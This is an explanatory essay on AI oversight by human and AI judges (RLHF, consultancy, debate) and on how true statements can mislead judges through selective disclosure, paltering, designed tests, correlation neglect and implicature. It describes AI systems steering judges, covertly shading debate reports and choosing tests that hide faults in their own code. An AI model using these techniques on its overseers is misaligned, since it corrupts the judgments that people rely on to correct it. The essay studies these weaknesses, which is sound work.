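# Persuasion that exploits a judge's biases without stating falsehoods, and what it means for AI oversight by judges

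## How judges are used to oversee AI, and what truthful persuasion is

Truthful persuasion is persuasion in which the speaker states nothing it believes to be false. It can still mislead, because the speaker chooses which facts to mention, what to imply, how to word the argument and how to fit it to the audience. This matters for AI safety because several methods of supervising AI systems rely on a *judge*, a person or AI model that reads arguments and decides which answer is right or better. In judge-based oversight, developers reward or accept an AI system's outputs according to the judge's verdicts, so they can end up rewarding a wrong answer if true statements mislead the judge.

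A judge might have to decide whether a new drug is safer than an old one. Ten trials have compared the two, with mixed results, and together they give no reason to think the new drug is safer. A persuader who wants the judge to favor the new drug picks out the trials in which it did well and reports each of them accurately. The persuader doesn't mention the other trials, but doesn't claim that there are none either. The judge has no time to search the medical literature and concludes that the new drug is safer, even though nobody has said anything false.

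### Why judges face arguments they cannot check

A judge with time and some medical training could look up the missing trials, but much of the work developers want from AI cannot be checked this way. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can do some tasks themselves, such as labelling an image, and a machine can learn by imitating them. They cannot do others but can recognise success, as in the paper's example of a robot doing a backflip. With a third kind of task, a person cannot tell whether the result is right even with an explanation, because the behaviour is too hard to understand or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice.

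Computer code is an everyday example. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour in AI systems when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. They hope to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably.

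Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find that developers rely on human judgement at every stage of the training meant to make models behave as people want, from curating data to auditing finished systems. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement and verification limited by the supervisor's expertise. The judge in the drug case has both problems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that AI safety research contains many such tasks, so AI systems doing that research could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, even if no system intended sabotage.

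### Four ways of using a judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer. Human time is expensive, so developers commonly train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model by trial and error until the second model scores its outputs highly. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), evaluation becomes costly and inconsistent as outputs grow longer and more complex, and ends up rewarding behaviour that "looks good" without being good.

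Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human judges with an AI judge. In constitutional AI, a well-known form of RLAIF, the judge applies principles written by people, so human judgement still enters indirectly. Developers also use AI judges outside training. Anthropic (2026) ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying, flattery and claiming that unfinished work was done. Such a judge has to recognise misleading speech, and it may have weaknesses of its own.

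Consultancy is a simpler arrangement, which researchers mostly use as a baseline. A single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer and replies to questions from a less capable judge. The persuader in the drug case is a consultant. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use is much the same, because one model gives an answer and one person decides whether to accept it.

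In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, or one criticises the other's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the version with a critic. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and the critic's argument, and its verdict becomes a reward label for the stronger model that produced the answer.

### The 2018 proposal and its premise

Irving and colleagues proposed supervising AI by debate. In their basic game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as possible.

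Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration in advance and does not need to. The possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both agents are strong and each picks the most damaging reply, the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice can judge from one game of Go which of two strong players is probably better.

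Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question *q*. If one agent supplies a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can then answer with any *y*, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which researchers believe to be far larger than NP.

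In a debate about how many primes lie below some huge number, the opponent can narrow a false answer down to a claim the judge can check. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie below half of that number. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, Bob names the wrong quarter, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

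The whole proposal rests on the paper's central claim that lying is harder for a debater than refuting the lie is for its opponent. If that is so, Irving and colleagues hope that the best strategy for both agents will be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say the claim has to be tested empirically in each setting. The original rules also penalize lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* explains that a judge should automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. Given both the claim and the penalty, an optimal debater should never lie.

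### Where the premise stops

The drug persuader has told no lie, so the penalty never applies. The descent that worked for the primes does not start either, because none of the persuader's statements contains the error. The judge makes it by drawing a conclusion about the drug in general from the trials presented. An opponent can still dispute that inference or add information, for instance by bringing up the missing trials, but the premise gives no reason to think either is easier than misleading the judge in the first place. The situation changes if the rules make the persuader commit to a claim about all ten trials, because that claim can be false.

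In a debate, the persuader states an answer as well as arguments for it, and defending an answer it believes is false might already count as lying. Irving and colleagues sometimes use the word this way. In their image experiment, the debaters could reveal only genuine pixels, but they still called the one arguing for the wrong label "the liar". By contrast, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) argues that a speaker lies only if it believes what it says is false, and that a debater defending an assigned side may have no such belief. A persuader can also leave the conclusion unstated and let the judge draw it. Under either definition, oversight depends on whether an opponent can find a false statement that can be checked, and a careful persuader can avoid making one.

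The 2018 proposal, *AI safety via debate*, partly addresses misleading truths. It expresses the hope that convincing a judge will come to mean revealing subtle arguments "rather than misleading salesmanship", and suggests instructing judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes. That is sensible, but it depends on the opponent noticing the trick and the judge following the explanation. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models the conditions under which debate tracks the truth, because in some debates misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

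Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that honest debaters still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They distinguish an agent's task objective, such as winning the debate, from its latent objective, meaning any further effect it pursues through its messages. Many strategies may do well enough at the task, which leaves the agent free to choose the one that best serves its latent objective. In the debate protocol they analyse, a debater reports a long series of probabilities and loses a challenge only if a report is off by more than a set tolerance. It can therefore shade every report slightly in one direction without losing a challenge, and the information this carries about some hidden matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The final verdict stays correct, and the harm comes from the messages'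 other effects. The result therefore does not show that true statements defeat debate, but it does show that rules on accuracy can leave a debater a good deal of freedom in what it conveys.

### Random error and bias

A judge's *bias* is a tendency to err in the same direction in similar cases. This makes it much more useful to a persuader than random error, which can go either way, as when a tired judge misreads a sentence.

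Suppose nine judges independently assess an argument, and each has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the right verdict, with errors that are random. A majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose that all nine tend to assume the trials they are shown are the only ones that exist, so that each has only a 30 per cent chance of being right on the drug question. The majority is then right about 10 per cent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. Similarly, if every numerical score equals the true value plus a shared bias *b* plus independent noise with variance σ², the average of *n* scores has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*n*, and adding judges reduces only the second term.

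*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains what judges' systematic errors mean for debate. It treats the human judge as a source that answers any question with some randomness. Repeating a question enough times can correct for the randomness but not for systematic errors, so the procedure has to find different questions that avoid those errors.

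A persuader can also plan around a judge's biases because, unlike random errors, they push the judge in a predictable direction. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias* (2025), name two biases likely to matter in oversight: confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine reports. AI judges have their own biases, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) notes egocentric reasoning among them.

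### Three things "non-deceptive" can mean

People sometimes call persuasion non-deceptive when they mean only that it contains no false statements. That description covers three different situations, and a version of the drug example fits each.

In the original version of the example, the persuader knows about all ten trials, does not believe the new drug is safer, and quotes the favourable results so that the judge will believe it is. This is *paltering*, the active use of true statements to create a false impression, and psychologists class it as deception. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), which reports experiments on negotiation, distinguishes it from the two forms of deception that earlier research recognised: lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which is passive and makes no claim. A palterer may also leave things out,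 but says true things to steer the listener. *Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) reaches a similar definition by dividing a full lie into three parts: an intent to deceive, words that are literally false, and a listener who ends up with a false belief. A palter has the intent and the resulting false belief, but not the false words.

Suppose instead that the persuader describes all ten trials truthfully and fairly. It has learned that judges respond well to fluent, confident prose and to being agreed with, so it writes that way. Part of the account's force then comes from fluency, confidence and agreement, which would have helped the old drug's case just as much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing outputs even when these make them less sceptical. "Deception" doesn't quite fit here, since the persuader doesn't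 intend to create a false belief. But this is still a poor way to reach a verdict, because writing this way would sway the judge whether or not the answer was right.

In a further variant, the persuader sincerely believes the new drug is safer and plainly states its honest reasons, but wins partly because the judge already assumed that newer medicines are better. The persuader did not intend to exploit this bias. Schauer and Zeckhauser exclude unintended misleading from their subject, and few people would blame the persuader here, but the judge may be just as wrong as the victim of a palter.

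These situations differ in what the persuader knew and wanted, which a judge often cannot tell from the text. That difference matters a great deal for assigning blame, but a training procedure that rewards an AI system whenever it convinces the judge gives the same reward in all of them.

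## Choosing which true facts to present

A numerical example shows how much the drug persuader gains by leaving trials out. Suppose that one of the two drugs is safer and that the judge starts with a probability of 1/2 that it is the new one. Each of ten independent trials has a probability of 0.6 of favouring the safer drug. The old drug is in fact safer, and the trials match the expected split, with six favouring the old drug and four the new.

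A trial is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to favour the new drug when that drug is safer as when the old one is. By Bayes' rule, the judge should therefore multiply the odds that the new drug is safer by 1.5 for each trial that favours it and divide them by 1.5 for each trial that doesn't. The persuader shows only the four favourable trials. A judge who treats these as all the evidence reaches odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which gives the false answer a probability of about 84 per cent. A judge who infers that the other six trials were unfavourable reaches odds of 1.5⁴/1.5⁶, or about 0.44 to 1, which gives it a probability of about 31 per cent.

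The first judge reaches 84 per cent because of *selection neglect*, which means treating the evidence shown as if it were all the evidence, or a fair sample of it. A persuader can usually exploit this, because the chance that at least one of the ten trials favours the wrong drug is over 99 per cent, and one such trial moves this judge from 50 to 60 per cent. More research makes the error larger. If twenty trials split twelve to eight, this judge, shown only the eight, reaches 96 per cent for the false answer, while a judge who takes account of all twenty falls to about 16 per cent.

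### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have known since 1981 that a suspicious listener can, in principle, defeat this tactic. That year, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers on speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) summarize that the speakers in both papers must tell the truth, but not necessarily the whole truth.

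Suppose many companies each have a drug with a safety score from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and each company can publish its score or stay silent. If buyers assume that a silent company's drug has the average score of 5.5, every company with a 6 or more does better by publishing. The silent companies then have scores from 1 to 5, so buyers should lower their estimate to 3, and companies with a 4 or a 5 now publish too. The estimate falls to 2, so companies with a 3 publish, and then to 1.5, so companies with a 2 publish. Only companies with a 1 have no reason to publish, and buyers can infer their score from their silence. Economists call this *unravelling*. Similarly, if a judge counts every missing trial of the new drug as unfavourable, the persuader has a reason to show all four favourable trials, since leaving one out would count against the drug. The judge can then work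 out that the other six were unfavourable, so the persuader gains nothing by hiding them.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The judge can verify whatever the persuader discloses.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The judge knows which conclusion the persuader wants.
- The judge knows what information the persuader has, and so what is missing.
- The judge reads silence as bad news, and the persuader expects this.

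The fourth is hard to satisfy when a judge oversees an AI system, because the system may have read far more than the judge. Suppose the judge sees four favourable trials and thinks it equally likely that there were four trials in total or ten. Four favourable results out of four would be strong evidence for the new drug, while four out of ten would be weak evidence against it. Even if the judge knows that the persuader shows every favourable trial, Bayes' rule now gives about 47 per cent for the new drug. A judge who knew that there were ten trials would reach 31 per cent, so the persuader has gained 16 percentage points even though the judge made no error.

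### How sceptical people are in practice

The last assumption on the list is psychological, and experiments have tested it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the missing information unless they got repeated feedback.

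Receivers in such a game might fail because they misjudge the sender's motives. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed that possibility by replacing the sender with a computer that followed a known rule. The computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Each participant first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about the rule correctly before starting, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

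In one task, participants whose first number was 150 then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the correct estimate for the average of all six was 110. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers and two 70s in place of the missing ones, so they had the same information but didn't need to infer anything. Their average answer was 109.8. The 74 people who had to infer the missing numbers answered 119.4 on average, about halfway between the correct estimate and the average of the visible numbers.

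To compare tasks, Enke wrote each estimate as *b* = (1 − χ)*b*ᴮ + χ*b*ᴺ plus random error, where *b*ᴮ is the correct estimate, *b*ᴺ is the average of the visible numbers, and χ measures neglect from 0 to 1. Across the eight tasks, having to infer the missing numbers raised χ by 0.4 to 0.6. Only about half of the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to assign them a stable rule, but 87 per cent of those either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them altogether, rather than correcting partly as the average might suggest.

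Several variations suggest that most people who went wrong had never thought of the missing numbers. When the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so there was no selection to correct for, people still averaged what they could see and ignored what they already knew about the rest. A short on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut neglect by about half. Neglect also rose when the visible numbers were awkward to add up, even though every missing number in those tasks was a 70 and so no harder to infer. If the same holds for judges reading arguments, a persuader could make an omission harder to notice by giving them a lot of detail to work through.

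The two experiments seem to disagree about the effect of feedback. Enke's participants did no better after six practice tasks in which they learned the true answer and what their estimate would have earned. But they did the tasks in pairs, so they got only three rounds of feedback, which showed how far off they were but not why. Jin and colleagues' finding is about repeated feedback in a game against human senders. Judges of AI systems often have less to learn from than either group, because people rely on judges mostly where nobody can look up the right answer afterwards.

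### Steering a rational judge

In the examples so far, the persuader needed the judge to overlook something or not to know how many trials there were. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can also steer a judge who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and regards the two mistakes as equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. (At exactly 50 per cent she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) The judge and the prosecutor both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

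The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. He must then report the full result honestly. If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he finds out the truth every time, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

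| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is guilty exactly half the time, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 out of 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

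The judge's beliefs are accurate throughout. Bayes' rule requires only that her possible beliefs average out to her starting belief, and they do, since she ends up at 0 per cent with probability 0.4 and at 50 per cent with probability 0.6, which averages 30 per cent. The prosecutor gains because her verdict depends on whether her belief reaches 50 per cent. Full evidence would make her more certain about the guilty defendants than she needs to be to convict, so he groups them with as many innocent ones as he can without pulling the group's probability of guilt below 50 per cent. In general, if the starting probability is *p* and the judge requires *t* to convict, his highest possible conviction rate is *p*/*t*, here 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

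The judge gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. A thorough investigation would have let her get all 100 right, but the prosecutor has kept her from gaining anything from the evidence. Raising the standard of proof reduces his advantage but does not remove it. If she required 90 per cent certainty, he could still obtain convictions in a third of cases, slightly more than the 30 per cent in which the defendant is guilty. Robertson adds loss aversion to the model and finds that the prosecutor benefits even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided the prosecutor does not underestimate her aversion.

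Unravelling does not protect the judge, because the prosecutor has avoided finding out facts that might hurt his case and so has nothing to hide. Similarly, an AI system that decides which tests to run on its own code could report every result in full but choose tests that seldom expose a fault.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result requires *commitment*, which means that the prosecutor chooses the investigation in advance, the judge knows what he chose, and the prosecutor cannot falsify or hide the outcome. They show that the result still holds if he can withhold findings, as long as the judge knows which investigation he carried out and can verify whatever he reports. Some institutions enforce something close to commitment. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, and major medical journals consider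 only clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. Registration would expose the drug persuader's missing trials, but a company could still register a trial designed, like the prosecutor's investigation, to give a favourable result often.

### Private tests and selective reports

The drug persuader has made no public commitment of this kind. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a sender that tests in private, as often as circumstances allow, and then discloses whichever results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests were run or what the undisclosed ones found. Under fairly general conditions, the sender can do as well as if it had committed publicly.

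In their main example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer adopts it only if the probability that it is good is at least 75 per cent. Suppose half of all companies can run just one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth three, and so on. Each company uses a test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes one time in five. It runs the test as often as it can and shows the customer only one pass, if it gets any. Taken at face value, one pass implies an 83 per cent probability that the product is good. But the customer knows that companies with bad products often get several tries, so a third of them have a pass to show. The correct probability is therefore 75 per cent, which is just enough for the customer to adopt. Customers end up adopting two thirds of all products, although only half are good. Two thirds is also the most that a company could achieve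 with a public commitment.

The customer correctly allows for selective disclosure, but the company anticipates this and chooses a test strict enough that one pass is still convincing. Arieli and Stewart's result requires two main conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have some response to unexpected disclosures that leaves the sender no better off than under commitment. The second condition always holds if the sender wants the same decision whatever the truth, as a persuader assigned to one side does. The receiver must also know how the number of tests varies across senders. The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, but there may be others in which the sender does worse.

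### Judges who misread the evidence

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader with full commitment does at least as well as one in any other communication game. No prosecutor could therefore get a rational judge with these beliefs and preferences to convict more than 60 per cent of the time. A judge who does not follow Bayes' rule may convict more often or less often than that.

de Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extend the analysis to a large class of such judges. Their method works whenever the judge's final belief is a fixed distortion of the correct one, so that anyone who knows her starting belief and what she should conclude can work out what she will conclude. The persuader can then solve the same problem as before, after replacing the judge's threshold with the correct belief that triggers it.

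Base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common something was to begin with, belongs to this class. Suppose the courtroom judge multiplies the strength of the evidence by the square root of the prior odds instead of the prior odds. She will then convict when the true probability of guilt is only about 40 per cent, and the prosecutor can raise the conviction rate from 60 to about 76 per cent. A conservative judge, who moves only part of the way from her starting belief to the correct one, is harder to persuade. If she moves halfway, she convicts only when the true probability of guilt reaches 70 per cent, and the prosecutor's best conviction rate falls to about 43 per cent. If she moves less than about 29 per cent of the way, even proof of guilt leaves her belief in guilt below 50 per cent, so the prosecutor never wins.

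A biased judge is therefore not always an easier target. A persuader does best with a judge that adopts any belief it suggests and worst with one that never changes its mind. De Clippel and Zhang prove that most of the other updating rules in the class they study, including Bayes' rule, cannot be ranked, because which of two rules serves the persuader better depends on the preferences involved. The persuader therefore has to know which bias the judge has. It also needs the commitment that Kamenica and Gentzkow assume.

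Conservatism protects less when the persuader can release information in stages. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), which studies gradual disclosure, points out that De Clippel and Zhang allow only a single experiment. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) analyse a receiver who always moves part of the way towards the correct belief. They find that splitting up the information, which never helps against a Bayesian, does help against this receiver in many of the settings that economists usually study. An AI system answering a judge's questions over several turns has ample opportunity to split up information in this way.

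### Counting the same evidence twice

De Clippel and Zhang's method does not cover *correlation neglect*, the error of treating pieces of evidence that share a source as independent. This error depends on how the evidence is divided up, so two presentations that should lead to the same belief can lead to different ones.

The drug persuader can exploit this bias with a single favourable trial. Suppose a journal article, a conference talk, a review and a press release all describe that trial, and the persuader cites each accurately without saying that they are independent. Based on this trial alone, the correct probability for the new drug is 60 per cent. A judge who mistakes the four reports for four separate trials reaches 84 per cent, the same as the judge who saw four real trials and overlooked six.

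Correlation neglect can also raise the prosecutor's maximum conviction rate to nearly 100 per cent. Suppose he uses a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 99 per cent of innocent ones. One such result should hardly change the judge's mind. But if he presents the same result in 85 separate reports and she treats them as independent, she becomes just over 50 per cent sure of guilt and convicts. She then convicts more than 99 per cent of all defendants.

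Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove a much more general result. With enough pieces of evidence, a sender can lead such a receiver to almost any belief it chooses in each possible state of the world, with a probability approaching one. A sender that wants the same belief whatever the truth can do this by repetition, as the prosecutor does. Making the receiver believe the opposite of the truth in every case takes a subtler arrangement.

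Their example of the subtler arrangement uses the same figures as the drug case, with a prior of 1/2 and ten signals that are each right 60 per cent of the time. The sender arranges for all ten signals to be right a third of the time, and for four to be right and six wrong the rest of the time. Each signal is then right with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.4) = 0.6, so checking any one source's record would not reveal the arrangement. But when six of the ten are wrong, a receiver who assumes the signals are independent gives the truth a probability of only about 31 per cent. The sender therefore misleads the receiver two thirds of the time, compared with at most one third if it could send only one signal. With more signals, each less informative, the sender can bring this figure arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

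Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. The sender commits to the whole arrangement in advance and may need a very large number of signals, while the receiver knows how reliable each source is but perceives no correlation between them. A receiver who understood the arrangement would get the right answer every time from the same signals that mislead this one two times in three. If the true answer is yes, either ten or four of the signals point to yes, and if it is no, either none or six do.

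## Implying something false by saying something true

Besides leaving out facts, a speaker can mislead by choosing a true sentence from which the listener will infer something false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives an example from an American court case. A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer who was under oath, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. Bronston said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but it suggested that Bronston had never had personal accounts in Switzerland, when in fact he had.

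What a listener reasonably infers from an utterance beyond its literal content is an *implicature*. The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term and explained the idea in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them. They expect the speaker to say what is true, to give as much information as the conversation needs, to be relevant and to be clear. The lawyer could have reasoned from two of these expectations, relevance and sufficient information, as follows:

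1. I asked whether Bronston himself had ever had a Swiss account.
2. Taken literally, his reply is only about his company.
3. If he is cooperating, the reply must still be relevant to my question and tell me as much as I need to know.
4. If he had ever had a personal account, he would have mentioned it, since that is what I asked about.
5. So he never had one.

People normally understand each other this way, and it usually works. It failed here because Bronston was not cooperating. Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. Bronston could have added "and so did I", which shows that his words did not strictly commit him to anything false. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction in 1973, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed that the answer did not fit the question and asked again.

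The drug persuader can use the same method. If the judge asks which way the evidence points, and the persuader replies that patients in four independent trials had fewer serious side effects on the new drug, the judge will infer that the trials generally favour it. This differs slightly from selection neglect. Many of Enke's participants seem never to have thought about the numbers they couldn't see, whereas this judge may have thought about other trials and concluded that a cooperative speaker would have mentioned any unfavourable ones. A reminder that evidence may be missing helps with selection neglect, but this judge needs a reason to doubt that the speaker is cooperating. A debate provides that reason, because each debater is openly trying to win. The judge still has to apply that doubt every time a debater says something relevant and true.

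### What paltering gains and costs

Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, which means deliberately misleading someone with true statements. In one pilot, 100 people read definitions of paltering, lying by commission and lying by omission, then classified nine examples. They got 7.9 right on average and were as accurate on palters as on the other two. In the other pilot, 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School described their own habits. Fifty-two per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 per cent said they told outright lies that often. About a third considered their palters honest, while 5 per cent considered their lies honest.

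People were also more willing to palter than to lie, even when paltering paid less. In the first experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group chose between admitting the failures and lying that there had never been any. The other group chose between admitting them and replying that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather. Telling the truth gave participants a 30 per cent chance of earning a dollar, paltering 60 per cent and lying 80 per cent. The palter was chosen by 71 per cent of those offered it, and the lie by 55 per cent.

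The second experiment tested how well paltering works face to face. Eighty students each played the owner of land that would be worth much more to a commercial developer than to a home builder. A trained research assistant played a buyer who secretly planned a commercial development. The experimenters prompted every student to ask the buyer directly about commercial development. Depending on the condition, the buyer admitted the plan, lied about it, or paltered by saying that the buyer's firm had only developed residential property before.

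| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average lowest price accepted | Trust in buyer before the truth came out (1–7) | Buyer's honesty, rated afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.8 | 2.3 |

The palter misled sellers almost as often as the lie and lowered their price almost as much, and neither difference was statistically significant. Asking the right question did not protect the sellers, and they trusted the paltering buyer as much as the truthful one until the researchers told them about the plan. In a later online experiment with 155 people, participants who learned that a buyer had paltered judged him to be as unethical as one who had lied.

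Paltering was less profitable when both sides were real participants. Rogers and colleagues had 98 pairs negotiate over the same land by text chat, and told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly. Among pairs that reached a deal, buyers told to palter made 16 per cent more profit. But 15 per cent of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2 per cent for buyers told to answer honestly. When these failures are included, the average profits were almost identical, at $10.6 million and $10.5 million. The comparison is less clear because a fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway. Sellers could partly protect themselves by refusing to sell, an option that a judge who has to pick one of two answers doesn't have.

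Speakers judged paltering less harshly than targets did. When 258 people considered the same misleading answer about a used car, those imagining themselves as the seller rated the seller's ethics at 3.4 out of 7, and those imagining themselves as the buyer gave 2.5. The gap was larger in the chat negotiations, where paltering buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 and the sellers, once they knew the truth, gave them 2.8. In the last experiment, 255 people imagined paltering about a car's engine, and they rated themselves as less ethical when the buyer had asked directly about the engine than when they had brought it up themselves.

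One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after an investigation into other papers concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. Her co-authors on many papers have since published what they know about who handled the data. In Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, which covers the paltering research, three of the four others say that Gino helped collect data only for the survey of executives. The fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, answered "don't know" for every study. The survey's figure of 52 per cent therefore deserves more caution than the experiments do, although Todd Rogers has posted the survey data online. *Paper #49* records the co-authors' answers and does not check the data.

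### Why listeners miss it

Steven McCornack's *Information Manipulation Theory* (1992) builds on Grice. It holds that people deceive by secretly violating one or more of the expectations that listeners bring to a conversation. A lie violates the expectation that a speaker will be truthful. Bronston's answer violated the expectations that a speaker will be relevant and give enough information, and deliberate vagueness violates the expectation that a speaker will be clear. The deception works because the listener still assumes that the speaker is meeting all of these expectations.

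Timothy Levine's *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) explains why listeners rarely question that assumption. People believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to deceive, an implausible or inconsistent story, or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this sensible, because most of what people say is honest and constant suspicion would make communication very difficult. But it also means people miss many of the lies they hear.

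Even when people are looking for lies, they do little better than chance. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54 per cent of the time. They correctly identified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, which fits the idea that people tend to believe what they are told.

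These figures do not transfer directly to truthful persuasion. A person asked whether a palter is a lie should answer no, so a high score on such a test would be little evidence that they had not been misled. The theories apply better, and they suggest that misleading truths should be at least as hard to catch as lies. Levine argues that people usually discover lies later, by comparing what someone said with other evidence. For a palter, that comparison confirms the statement. Someone who checked the freezing-weather story about the used car would find it was true, and might trust the seller more. To catch the palter, the listener has to notice that the misleading claim was only implied, and then check it. This can be done, though, and some human judges of AI debates have noticed biased presentation.

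Misleading truths also get past institutions that check facts. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) examined links about COVID-19 vaccines that American users saw in early 2021. One of the most viewed was a newspaper story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The headline was accurate and said officials were investigating, but it implied that the vaccine had killed him. Nearly 55 million people saw the story, about six times the total views of everything fact-checkers had marked as false.

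Allen and colleagues measured in survey experiments how headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated, then used the results to predict the effect of thousands of other headlines. Content marked as false did more harm per view, but few people saw it. Unmarked content that cast doubt on vaccines reached so many people that its estimated total effect was 46 times as large. These estimates measure stated intentions, not how many people went unvaccinated. The comparison also depends on what Facebook users saw, so it does not show that a true headline persuades better than a false one. It does show that a check on literal accuracy can work fairly well and still leave most of the harm in place.

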